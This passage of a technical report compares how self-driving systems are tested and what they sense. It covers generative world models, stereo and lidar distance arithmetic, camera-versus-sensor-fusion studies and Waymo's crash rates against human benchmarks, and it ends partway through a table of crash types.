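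Wayve's models have developed in a similar direction. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model in which engineers can set the car's speed and curvature, the weather, the type of junction and the position of each road user. Wayve built its successor, GAIA-3, for testing, and gave it 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. In *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, James (2025) reports Wayve's claim that early studies show simulated tests closely mirror road results, but gives no figures for the match. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to check whether such models are suitable for safety evaluation.

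NVIDIA ran four driving programs through 501 scenes, first in a simulator that reconstructs each scene from real recordings, then in OmniDreams. The programs ranked in the same order in both simulators by their total number of collisions and departures from the road, so a developer choosing between them would have made the same choice with either.

That evidence is useful, but the test was easy. Three of the four programs were the same model with four, two and one cameras. The test counted a collision only if the car was within 4 m of the recorded path, where the reconstruction is most reliable, so a program that swerved 5 m off the path and then crashed got no penalty for the crash. The reference was also another simulator rather than real driving.

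OmniDreams can't test everything that matters for the hazards in the earlier calculations:

- **Small objects.** Its images are 1,280 pixels wide, which is about 11 pixels per degree for the 120° front camera. At 109 m, an adult is 9 or 10 pixels high and debris 15 cm high is smaller than one pixel. With a 30° telephoto view, the debris is still only about 3 pixels high.
- **Fast reactions.** The four-camera version generates video in blocks of about half a second, and the driving program can change its plan only between blocks. At 108 km/h the car travels 16 m in that time, so the simulator can't show the benefit of a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds.
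- **Decisions by other people.** Separate software usually determines where other road users go, and OmniDreams draws them there. A realistic-looking pedestrian is no evidence that a real one would have stepped out at that moment.

Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

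### Telling useful prediction from plausible video

A company might use a world model to ask whether its car would have avoided a crash if it had been driving more slowly. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, an investigator would want to see the same girl run out from behind the same SUV while the Waymo approached at 20 km/h.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models can answer such questions. The usual method gives the model the moments before the event and a different action for the car, and the model generates a possible future. Those moments may not reveal that anyone is about to appear, so the generated future often lacks the event the investigator wants to study.

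Real driving never shows what would have happened otherwise, so the team used the CARLA simulator, which can run the same world several times. Each of the 186 cases had three runs. In the first, the car drove normally and something happened, such as another car emerging from a side street. In the second, the same thing happened but the car braked, accelerated or stopped. In the third, the car repeated its new action but the event did not happen. A score of 1 meant that the world model's video matched the second run, and 0 meant that it matched the third.

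The team tested two open models, Vista and DrivingWorld. For cars emerging from side streets, they scored 0.29 and 0.25, so their videos were closer to a world in which the other car never appeared. The videos still looked fluent. When the team also gave the models footage of what had really happened, redrawn from the car's new position, the average over all cases rose from 0.38 to 0.70 for Vista and from 0.31 to 0.67 for DrivingWorld. Nearly all of that gain came from the redrawn footage, and the models mostly filled in gaps and cleaned up the picture.

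The test covered only one second of prediction, during which the other road users didn't react, and both models date from 2024. A larger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though, because the problem is in the question the models were given. Waymo's and Wayve's tools let engineers place other road users in the scene, which should help if the engineers know where everyone was. Rahmani and colleagues write that earlier surveys of traffic simulation neglected several requirements, including validity under changed actions.

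**Unfamiliar actions.** Most training footage shows competent driving, so it contains few swerves. Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth drift of half a metre to one side over five seconds and used a separate network to measure how far the car moved in the generated video. On average over 1,500 runs, the car moved in the right direction but less far than commanded. A program that practises in such a simulator may learn to correct too weakly. A tester should repeat this with harder actions, such as full braking or a sharp swerve, and plot the commanded movement against the generated movement.

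**Physical consistency.** In a generated video, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h should stop after about 14 m, and a cyclist who passes behind a lorry should reappear on the other side at a time that fits their speed. Testers can also run an ordinary detector on the generated images and check whether it finds each road user where the simulator placed them. How real a video looks is a poor guide to how useful it is for testing. When NVIDIA switched to a faster decoder, the realism score got much worse, from 24.8 to 45.4, but the score for detecting vehicles fell only from 0.400 to 0.376.

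**Rare events.** Developers don't have enough footage of elephants on roads to check a simulated one. But they can remove a whole category of event from the training data, such as lorries shedding their loads, and compare the model's simulations with the removed recordings. Holding back random clips is a weaker test, because similar clips remain in the training set.

Simulating rare events also doesn't show how often they happen on real roads. If a car crashes in 1% of simulated cut-ins, and a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles, the estimate is one such crash per million miles. If the cut-ins are actually three times as common, the crash rate is three times as high, however good the simulated video is.

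### The internal models of human drivers

People also seem to predict how the world will behave. Sohn and colleagues mention that drivers combine what they see with traffic rules and an internal model of the environment, including the physics of driving.

The best evidence for such models comes from laboratories. Astronauts trying to catch a ball in orbit got ready too early, as if gravity were about to speed it up. People who practise moving a handle against a sideways force veer the opposite way when the force disappears, which suggests they had learned to cancel it in advance. On the road, the best sign is that experienced drivers can steer for a few seconds without seeing anything.

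However, these predictions can be surprisingly poor. In simulator experiments, drivers had to change lanes with the road hidden. They typically turned the wheel towards the new lane and then back to the centre, but left out the opposite turn that straightens the car, so they headed off the road. The same people change lanes every day without trouble, presumably because they correct the car's path by eye as they go.

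Some skills that look like prediction may not need a model. If the image of the car ahead is 2° wide and growing by 0.5° per second, dividing the width by the growth rate gives about four seconds until impact. A driver could brake on that signal without knowing the distance, the speed or anything about physics.

A trained network and a driver both form expectations and learn from being wrong. Beyond that, the likeness is mostly an analogy. Researchers can decode a network's prediction and look at it, but they can only infer a driver's from behaviour, and these experiments don't show that the brain predicts the next image in detail. The training also differs. OmniDreams learned from general video and about 21,500 hours of driving footage, equal to some 30 years of driving two hours a day. A learner driver needs perhaps a few dozen hours of lessons, after about 17 years of watching things move.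 A company that says its car "imagines" the road as a person does is describing a design idea, and tests would be needed to show whether the car predicts as well as a person does.

### Detailed maps as stored knowledge

A world model stores knowledge about how scenes change, while a detailed map stores what is in a particular place. The maps used for driving automation record lane lines, road edges, stop lines, crossings, signs and traffic lights far more precisely than a navigation app needs. Drivers remember similar details of roads they know, such as a junction hidden behind a hedge.

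Waymo describes its maps as a "prior", the statistical term for what one believes before seeing new data. It treats the map as another input alongside the sensors, most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. With the map, the car can use more of its computing power on whatever is new or moving. The maps also speed up Waymo's validation in a new city.

A map can help a car recognize a stop sign in fog. Suppose the fog leaves only a vague shape, which is twice as likely to appear if there is a stop sign as if there isn't. Without a map, the car might start with a 1% probability of a sign at that spot, and the shape raises it to about 2%. If the map shows a sign and is right 99% of the time, the shape raises the probability from 99% to about 99.5%.

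The same arithmetic shows the danger of an outdated map. Suppose workers removed the sign yesterday, and the camera's clear view of the spot is 20 times more likely if there is no sign. The car would still put the probability of a sign at 83%. Stopping for a missing sign is fairly harmless, but driving into a closed lane that the map shows as open could be serious. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously, but a map can't include a lane closure that police made ten minutes ago. Waymo's November recall over closed motorway lanes shows that the car also has to recognize such changes itself.

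A tester can check how a car uses its map by deleting a stop line from the map, adding one that doesn't exist, or shifting a lane by half a metre. The car should slow down or become more cautious when the map and the cameras disagree, and should still find a clearly visible stop line without the map.

### What vision-language models add and lack

Vision-language models store broader knowledge because their training data includes descriptions of floods, parades and police officers directing traffic, most of which are rare in driving data. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to give its driving software hints about unusual scenes. Waymo finds such models good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness. A faster system that combines sensor data does the driving, and a separate safety layer checks each proposed path against physical limits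 and traffic law.

How much slowness matters depends on the scene. A model that takes two seconds to interpret an officer's gesture is fast enough when the car is waiting at a junction, but at 108 km/h the car travels 60 m in that time. Interpreting the gesture also isn't enough. Waymo gives an officer using hand signals as its example of what these models are good for, but in the collision behind its recall over police signals, the car was already following the officer's signals when something hid the officer.

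*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 open-source vision-language models on driving. In the first three levels of the test, the models use images to answer questions about what is in the scene and where, how it fits together across cameras and time, and what will happen next. In the fourth level, they drive in 100 closed-loop scenarios, and their score is the product of progress, safety and efficiency.

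The models' spatial judgement was erratic. Their scores for estimating the distance to the nearest object ranged from 4.5 to 63.3 out of 100, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 6 for marking where a described object was in the image. The low marking scores may partly reflect the format of the models' answers, since training one model on this task raised its score from 1 to 80. ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, had the highest score for predicting what another road user would do (78.9) and the lowest for estimating the distance to the nearest object.

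Models that answered questions better tended to drive better. The correlation with the driving score was 0.66 for the first level, 0.60 for the second and 0.42 for the third. That fits Waymo's view that spatial skills are the weak point, but with only 15 models the differences between these correlations could be due to chance.

Driving scores were low and uneven. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, had the highest average, 12.6, but its scores for the ten types of scenario ranged from 0.2 to 43.9. Nine of the 15 models averaged below 2. The benchmark requires models to control the steering and pedals directly, which Waymo does not let such models do. The strongest commercial systems were not tested.

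The most encouraging result came from training a model that drove badly, with a score of 0.9, on the image questions it had done worst on. Its driving score rose to 8.0 without any driving practice. Training only on distance and location questions raised the score to 4.9, and training only on predicting other road users raised it to 4.6. Learning to answer questions about still images and short clips improved the model's driving, but its best score was still below that of Gemma 3 without extra training.

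## Deciding whether cameras are enough

An image records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, so a car that relies on cameras has to calculate the distances and speeds that lidar and radar measure. Whether cameras are enough depends on how accurate the calculations are and whether better measurements would prevent crashes.

### Calculating distance from images

An adult 50 m away and a small child 25 m away can look the same size in an image. Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR makes stereo cameras, gives this example in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. On a camera with 32 pixels per degree, a 1.7 m adult and an 85 cm toddler would both be about 62 pixels tall.

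The rest of the image usually shows whether the figure is a nearby toddler or an adult farther away. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the toddler's feet appear 110 pixels below the horizon and the adult's appear 55 pixels below it. This method doesn't work if a parked car hides the feet, and at long range even a slight slope makes it unreliable. At 100 m, a 0.1° slope that the software doesn't account for changes the distance estimate by about 12 m.

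A stereo pair, two cameras side by side, gives a more direct calculation. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift is *fB*/*z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the baseline (the distance between the cameras) and *z* is the distance to the object. Software finds the same point in both images, measures the shift and solves for *z*. If it misjudges the shift by Δ*d* pixels, the distance is wrong by about

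Δ*z* = *z*² × Δ*d* / (*f* × *B*)

A stereo camera with a focal length of 1,833 pixels has 32 pixels per degree straight ahead. With a baseline of 0.3 m and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, its depth error at 100 m is 10,000 × 0.25 / (1,833 × 0.3), or about 4.5 m.

The same geometry applies to a driver's eyes, which are about 6.3 cm apart and can detect a difference in angle of roughly 20 arcseconds.

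| Distance | Shift between the two images | Error of the stereo pair | Error of two eyes, from stereo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 27 pixels | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 50 m | 11 pixels | 1.1 m | 4 m |
| 100 m | 5.5 pixels | 4.5 m | 15 m |
| 200 m | 2.7 pixels | 18 m | 60 m |

The cameras also have to stay aligned. If one turns by 0.01° relative to the other, the shift changes by 0.32 pixels, which adds an error of nearly 6 m at 100 m. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*, a paper by NODAR's engineers, shows that the angles between two cameras 1.2 m apart on a car changed from frame to frame on a motorway. Mounting the cameras that far apart cuts the matching error at 100 m to about 1.1 m, but a longer mount also bends more. NODAR sells software that can correct the alignment in every frame. Stereo matching also needs visible texture, so it works poorly on the blank side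 of a white trailer.

Networks can also learn to estimate distance from examples, using the sizes of familiar objects, perspective and shading. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla probably does this because its front cameras are too close together for triangulation. With cameras 5 cm apart, the error at 100 m in the example above would be 27 m. In 2019, Weinberger and colleagues turned distances estimated from images into a point cloud like lidar's, which made detection much more accurate. Learned estimates are most likely to fail on objects that differ from the training examples, such as an unusually small car.

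### How people manage

The table shows that having two eyes helps little in judging distance beyond about 50 m. Drivers rely instead on the sizes of familiar objects, where an object meets the road, which objects hide others, and how the scene moves as they drive. Many countries let people with sight in only one eye drive ordinary cars.

Drivers can also judge the time to impact from how fast an object appears to grow, but only once the growth is noticeable. The image of an object of width *w* at distance *z*, approaching at speed *v*, grows at about *wv*/*z*² radians per second. For a stopped car 1.8 m wide and 100 m ahead of a driver at 108 km/h, that is 0.0054 radians per second. In laboratory studies, the slowest growth people reliably notice is around 0.003 radians per second, which this car would reach at 134 m. The driver needs 109 m to stop, so there is less than a second to spare.

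A camera can use the same cue. In the example, the stopped car is 33 pixels wide in the image and grows by about 10 pixels per second. Measuring that growth over half a second, with a quarter-pixel error at each end, gives the time to impact, 3.3 seconds, to within about a quarter of a second. A self-driving car can therefore time its braking well from camera images even when its distance estimate is poor, but it travels 15 m during the half-second measurement.

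Stereo is worse for measuring speed. Two readings taken one second apart, each with an error of 4.5 m, give a closing speed that could be wrong by 23 km/h.

### Measuring distance and speed directly

Each nanosecond on a lidar's timer corresponds to 15 cm of range, so a timer accurate to 0.2 nanoseconds gives the distance to within 3 cm, whether the object is 10 m or 100 m away.

Lidar records fewer points on an object as distance increases. Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal (2026) show a frame in *CLOCs-R* in which a car 14 m away received about 2,000 points and one 63 m away received 39. They cite an earlier lidar detector that missed many distant cars with fewer than ten points. Dark surfaces return less light, and very reflective signs can distort the points around them, a problem Waymo says it redesigned its lidar to avoid. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast Cheeky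 Pint that lidar can do better or worse than a camera in fog, depending on the size of the particles in the air.

Radar measures speed from the frequency shift of its echo, which is 2*vf*/*c* for a closing speed *v*, a transmitted frequency *f* and the speed of light *c*. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, a closing speed of 108 km/h shifts the echo by about 15,400 hertz. Beuck and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the speed readings from a radar-only detector lowered its score from 38.0 to 29.1 out of 100.

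Radar's speed reading also causes a well-known weakness. When a car drives at 30 m/s, every stationary object ahead approaches at 30 m/s, including guardrails, signs, bridges and a van that has broken down in the lane. Conventional radar cannot reliably measure height, so software that ignores stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges may also ignore the van. Radar also measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, so a cyclist crossing at right angles appears stationary. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary radar processing leaves very few points on each object, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Newer radars that measure height reduce some of these problems.

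### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the main advocate of camera-only driving. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, made the company's best-known argument for it at a company event in 2019. Miller recounts that Karpathy told the audience they had driven there using vision and a neural network, and said, "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes." Human drivers show that images contain enough information to drive.

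Karpathy also pointed out that roads are designed for eyes. Lidar can't read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, so every self-driving car has to interpret images very well. He argued that lidar adds little to a car that can do this, and called it a crutch that gives a false sense of progress. The strongest version of this argument is that engineers who rely on lidar put off a problem they have to solve anyway.

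Tesla then argues that software can extract the information in the images. In 2021 Karpathy said that a vision-only system trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, with distances from radar and labels from people, significantly outperformed Tesla's earlier combination of cameras and radar. According to Miller, Tesla estimates that its cars can detect vehicles about 250 m ahead on motorways. Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who now runs Tesla's AI work, as saying in early 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem.

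Cost strengthens the case for cameras. Miller estimates that in 2019 sensors and computers might have added more than $100,000 to the cost of a Waymo and about $2,000 to that of a Tesla. For 500,000 cars, that would be $50 billion against $1 billion. A company can put cheap hardware in every car it sells and collect data from those cars. By 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of data from cars using Autopilot, while Waymo had about ten million.

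Elon Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. Electrek quotes a statement from August 2025 in which he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to increase safety.

### Replies to the argument from two eyes

Human drivers show that vision can support human-level driving when a human brain interprets it, but not that a car's network can do the same. Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that AI systems recognise patterns and struggle with situations they have never encountered. Networks have improved a lot since then, but *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026), an article in a German engineering newspaper, describes unusual scenarios as still a problem for both Tesla and companies that combine sensors. Lidar can detect an unfamiliar object in the road without recognising it, but it can't determine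 what a police officer wants drivers to do.

Miller correctly adds that drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose grip, but a car can have cheap microphones and motion sensors without lidar. Miller's claim that cameras can't match the eye in low light is also weak. NODAR lists a camera that needs only about 1.5 photons for the signal to equal the noise. That is a manufacturer's figure, but it suggests that the sensor chip is no longer the obvious limit.

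A camera-only car with human-level vision could still be safer than a typical driver. Its cameras can cover every direction at once, its computer doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, and its faster reactions can make up for seeing no further than a person at night.

Dolgov accepts part of this argument. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he said cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. For a driverless car that is much safer than human drivers, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early." On this view, a camera-only system improves quickly with more data and then stalls, because its remaining failures happen when the images lack the necessary information.

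Dolgov said that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the last. If a car has to respond correctly to a million pedestrians, 99% reliability means 10,000 failures, and 99.9999% means one. According to Carscoops, Dolgov's examples included a pedestrian whom lidar detected in a Phoenix dust storm when the cameras showed almost nothing.

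He described a stranger case on Cheeky Pint. A Waymo was edging around a stopped bus when its software detected a pedestrian on the far side, and the car slowed and moved over before the person came into view. Engineers found that lidar pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy signal from the person's moving feet. A camera at the right height might also have recorded the feet if there had been enough light.

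These cases show that lidar can provide information a camera misses, but a company picks its best examples for a talk. The cases don't show how often this happens, or that the safety curve flattens. Waymo says that more than 200 million driverless miles have made it clear that cameras aren't enough, but the cars drove those miles with all their sensors, so the mileage alone can't show how they would have done with only cameras.

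The argument also depends on speed. A car whose cameras show little in fog or glare can slow down or pull over if it detects the problem. The American investigation of Tesla concerns whether its cars do detect it. A camera-only car might be safe enough but slower at night and more likely to stop in bad weather, which may not be good enough for a taxi company that wants to run all day in every season.

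### What the companies fit

| System | Cameras | Lidar and radar | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 lidars and 6 radars, combined with the cameras | Driverless taxis |
| Tesla | 8 | None in use | Supervised driving and a small robotaxi service |
| Mobileye SuperVision | 11 | Cameras provide the all-round view | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
| Mobileye Chauffeur and Drive | All-round cameras | Separate lidar and radar system as a backup | Eyes off the road, or driverless |

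The counts in the table come from Waymo's 2024 announcement. According to Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*, the previous generation had five lidars and six radars alongside its 29 cameras. On the new cars, short-range lidars add exact distances to the images from the 17-megapixel cameras, which matters for people standing close by and for opening doors.

After dropping radar, Tesla removed its ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022, according to Electrek. Miller reports that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, with a new unit that fed into the driving network. That conflicts with Musk's 2025 statement that Tesla had turned its radars off. Some cars may carry a radar that the driving software doesn't use. According to CEO Interviews, Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver. So camera-only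 driverless operation exists, but Tesla reports only 380,000 driverless miles, according to Carscoops.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, builds its products around cameras because they are cheap and can read signs, colours and lane markings. It adds lidar and radar when the person in the car is allowed to stop watching the road. Miller reports that Mobileye's camera system and its lidar and radar system can each drive the car alone. Waymo processes the data from all its sensors together. Mobileye's separate systems are easier to test one at a time, but Waymo's approach can combine two signals that are each too faint to act on alone.

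The price gap has shrunk. Miller writes that an early car lidar cost $75,000 in 2007 and some models cost about $500 by 2020, and cites projections that a full set of sensors might add $2,000 to $3,000 to a car by 2030. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that Waymo's newest hardware costs about as much as an advanced driver-assistance system. An extra $2,500 per car is still $1.25 billion for 500,000 cars, so cost remains an argument for using only cameras in ordinary cars, though it is a much weaker argument for taxis, which earn money all day.

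### When sensors disagree

Musk's question about which sensor to trust when two disagree is a real engineering problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each report an obstacle on 1% of clear roads, with independent errors. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes for nothing on about 2% of clear roads. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of obstacles but brakes for nothing on 0.01% of clear roads.

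When sensors disagree, the car can combine their measurements, weighting each by its accuracy, usually by one divided by the square of its typical error. If a camera puts a lorry at 100 m with an error of 4.5 m, and lidar puts it at 104 m with an error of 10 cm, the lidar reading counts about 2,000 times as much and the combined estimate is 104.0 m. In Waymo's software, encoders, which are networks that convert sensor data into internal numbers, feed a system that combines those numbers. Dolgov says the software doesn't make separate estimates from each sensor and compare them.

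Weighting works only if the car correctly estimates each sensor's current error. A camera facing the sun is much less accurate than usual, and software that still gives it its normal weight will combine a bad reading with a good one. A car with only cameras avoids this problem, but it has no independent measurement to show when they are wrong. Its cameras can also disagree, for example when two overlapping views give different distances.

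Waymos can drive on highways, although Musk said that sensor disagreement prevented it. Futurism reported that they had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, and Waymo has since added highways to its driverless service.

### Detection by distance

Tesla's claim that software can extract enough from images is partly testable. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes. They checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Adding up their categories gives these shares:

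| Distance | Found by the camera detector | Found by the lidar detector | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| 10–30 m | 58% | 69% | 80% |
| 30–50 m | 38% | 57% | 65% |
| Beyond 50 m | 23% | 38% | 42% |

Lidar did better than the camera at every distance, with the widest gap between 30 and 50 m. The camera detector found slightly more traffic cones (47% against 45%) because small objects reflect few laser pulses, but lidar found 71% of trucks and the camera only 49%. The camera's disadvantage was also larger behind the car (20 points) than in front (7 points). Cao and colleagues suggest this is because the wider rear lens spreads its pixels over a larger angle.

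The scoring made the test hard for cameras. An object counted as found only if the detector's outline, seen from above, overlapped the real one by at least 30%. A camera detector that recognised a pedestrian but placed her half a metre too far away would get no credit, although a car could still brake for her. The comparison mainly tests whether depth estimated from images matches measured depth, and with these detectors it didn't.

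Better software closed some of the gap. With the oldest of three camera detectors, the camera alone found 6.4% of pedestrians that lidar missed. With the newest, from 2023, it found 13.7%. This supports Elluswamy's view that much of the problem is AI, but the study can't show how far the improvement will go. The lidar on the nuScenes cars is also old, with only 32 beams, and Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by light or weather.

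The camera and lidar detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Between 10 and 30 m, both missed the same 20% of objects, compared with about 13% expected from independent failures. Beyond 50 m, the overlap was 58%, compared with 48%. Objects that are far away or mostly hidden are hard for both detectors, so multiplying the two failure rates makes a combined system look safer than it is. These results bear on an argument for multiple sensors from Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

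The evidence is mixed on whether radar can replace lidar at long range for a lower cost. In results that Beuck and colleagues collected from earlier systems, one that combined cameras and radar beat a lidar detector for cars 30 to 100 m away, but engineers had used lidar distances to train it, and it scored only 7 out of 100 at 60 to 100 m. On aiMotive, a dataset with labels out to about 200 m, adding radar to lidar hardly changed the overall score beyond 75 m. It raised the score from 0.464 to 0.550 at night but lowered accuracy in heavy rain, which the dataset's creators blamed on their simple way of combining the sensors.

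### Detection in bad weather

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested sensor combinations on K-Radar, a Korean dataset recorded in fog, rain and snow. The table gives average precision, out of 100, for locating ordinary cars up to 72 m ahead. The first two columns of scores are for one detector with and without lidar, and the last two are for another with and without a camera.

| Weather | Camera and radar | With lidar added | Lidar and radar | With camera added |
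|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 66.3 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 67.1 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Adding lidar raised scores in every condition, by 31 points in normal weather but only 9 in heavy snow. Describing lidar mainly as a backup for bad weather is therefore misleading. On this test, its biggest contribution was measuring exact distances in normal weather. Scores are higher in fog than in normal weather, probably because the fog scenes were easier, so it makes sense to compare columns but not rows.

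The final column uses Park and colleagues' own method for deciding how much to rely on the camera. People labelled recordings as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked by snow, rain or fog. The network used these labels to learn which parts of an image agreed with the lidar and radar, then gave the other parts less weight.

Without that training, the extra sensor could do harm, as Musk warned. When snow, rain or fog blocked the whole image, adding a camera in the ordinary way cut one detector's score from 38.8 to 25.4, while the new method kept it at 38.4. The other detector's score fell from 59.0 to 55.6 with the ordinary method but stayed at 59.0 with the new one. Letting the network work out which pixels to trust without the labels made both detectors less accurate than leaving the camera's input unweighted.

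The experiment confirms that a bad sensor can make a combined system worse, and shows that training can largely prevent this. But the bad sensor here was the camera, so a car that dropped lidar and radar to avoid disagreement between sensors would have kept the one that was failing. Park and colleagues didn't test a camera-only detector, and they measured detection only of ordinary cars, so their results don't show how well cameras alone detect a pedestrian in snow.

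Combining sensors also takes time. Adding the camera and the trust estimate slowed the second detector from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second. Each frame took 52 milliseconds longer, and a car at 108 km/h travels 1.6 m in that time.

### From detection to driving

In ordinary driving, more accurate detection may not change what the car does. A camera-only version of the planner in *MOJITO* (2026) scored 86.8 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. This supports the idea that images contain enough information for most driving, but NAVSIM scores are weak evidence of how well a car handles rare hazards.

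*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a harder test, in which programs drove in simulation with corrupted sensor data. The program that used only lidar often ran red lights, as Karpathy's argument would predict. The best program combined camera and lidar and adjusted how much it trusted each. It beat TransFuser, an older program with the same two sensors, by 10.5 points when the camera was corrupted, 8.5 when the lidar was, and 13.7 when both were. Cars with the same sensors can therefore perform very differently depending on how they combine the data.

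None of these experiments tests Dolgov's claim that camera-only safety stops improving. Testing it would require comparing the failures of two systems, one with lidar and radar and one without, as their training data grows. Both would need equally good software and the same amount of data. Waymo could do much of this by training a camera-only version of its software, running that version on its recorded drives, and reporting how much later than the full system it detected each relevant person. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 m during a half-second delay.

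## Comparing driving records with human drivers

A car whose detector misses more pedestrians may still be safer if it slows down more. The final check is therefore to compare how often self-driving cars crash with how often people would crash on the same streets. Crash rates reflect caution, maps, software faults and other people's mistakes, which detection scores leave out.

### Making the comparison fair

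Comparing the driving records of self-driving cars and human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. Making sure these figures measure the same thing for both is harder.

Companies running driverless cars in the United States must tell NHTSA about contact that causes damage, injury or death, while human drivers often don't call the police over a scratched bumper. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all its reported crashes with police records would make the cars look much worse than they are, so Waymo's safety page focuses on crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death.

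NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so analysts divide the recorded human rate by 0.68. In the areas where Waymo operates, this raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

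The human crash rate is nearly twice as high when counted in crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Driverless fleets are measured by their own crashed vehicles, so the fair human figure for comparison is 3.3.

Crash rates vary even more by road. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where Waymo drives and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's analysts adjust for this by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For example, if people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in both, their average rate is four. A robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles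 downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

Finally, comparisons with human drivers need to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. A supervised record measures the person and the software together, because the person behind the wheel prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused and may cause others by paying less attention.

### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives its crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault.

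| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or equivalent human-driven car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures replace the ones that circulated over the summer. Quartz (2026), for example, reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles, based on data only through March.

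The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for people driving the same distance. Chance matters a lot with so few crashes. The 95% interval for the underlying number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The injury figure is much more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes.

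Results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, and they would have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, the human benchmark is about ten such crashes and Waymo had none, which is hard to explain by chance.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed source for the method. It covers 56.7 million miles driven through the end of January 2025. The researchers matched the human benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations, and sorted crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction, with an injury crash rate 96% below the benchmark (95%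 interval 87% to 99%). Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data.

Waymo's newer data show the same pattern in injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
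| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

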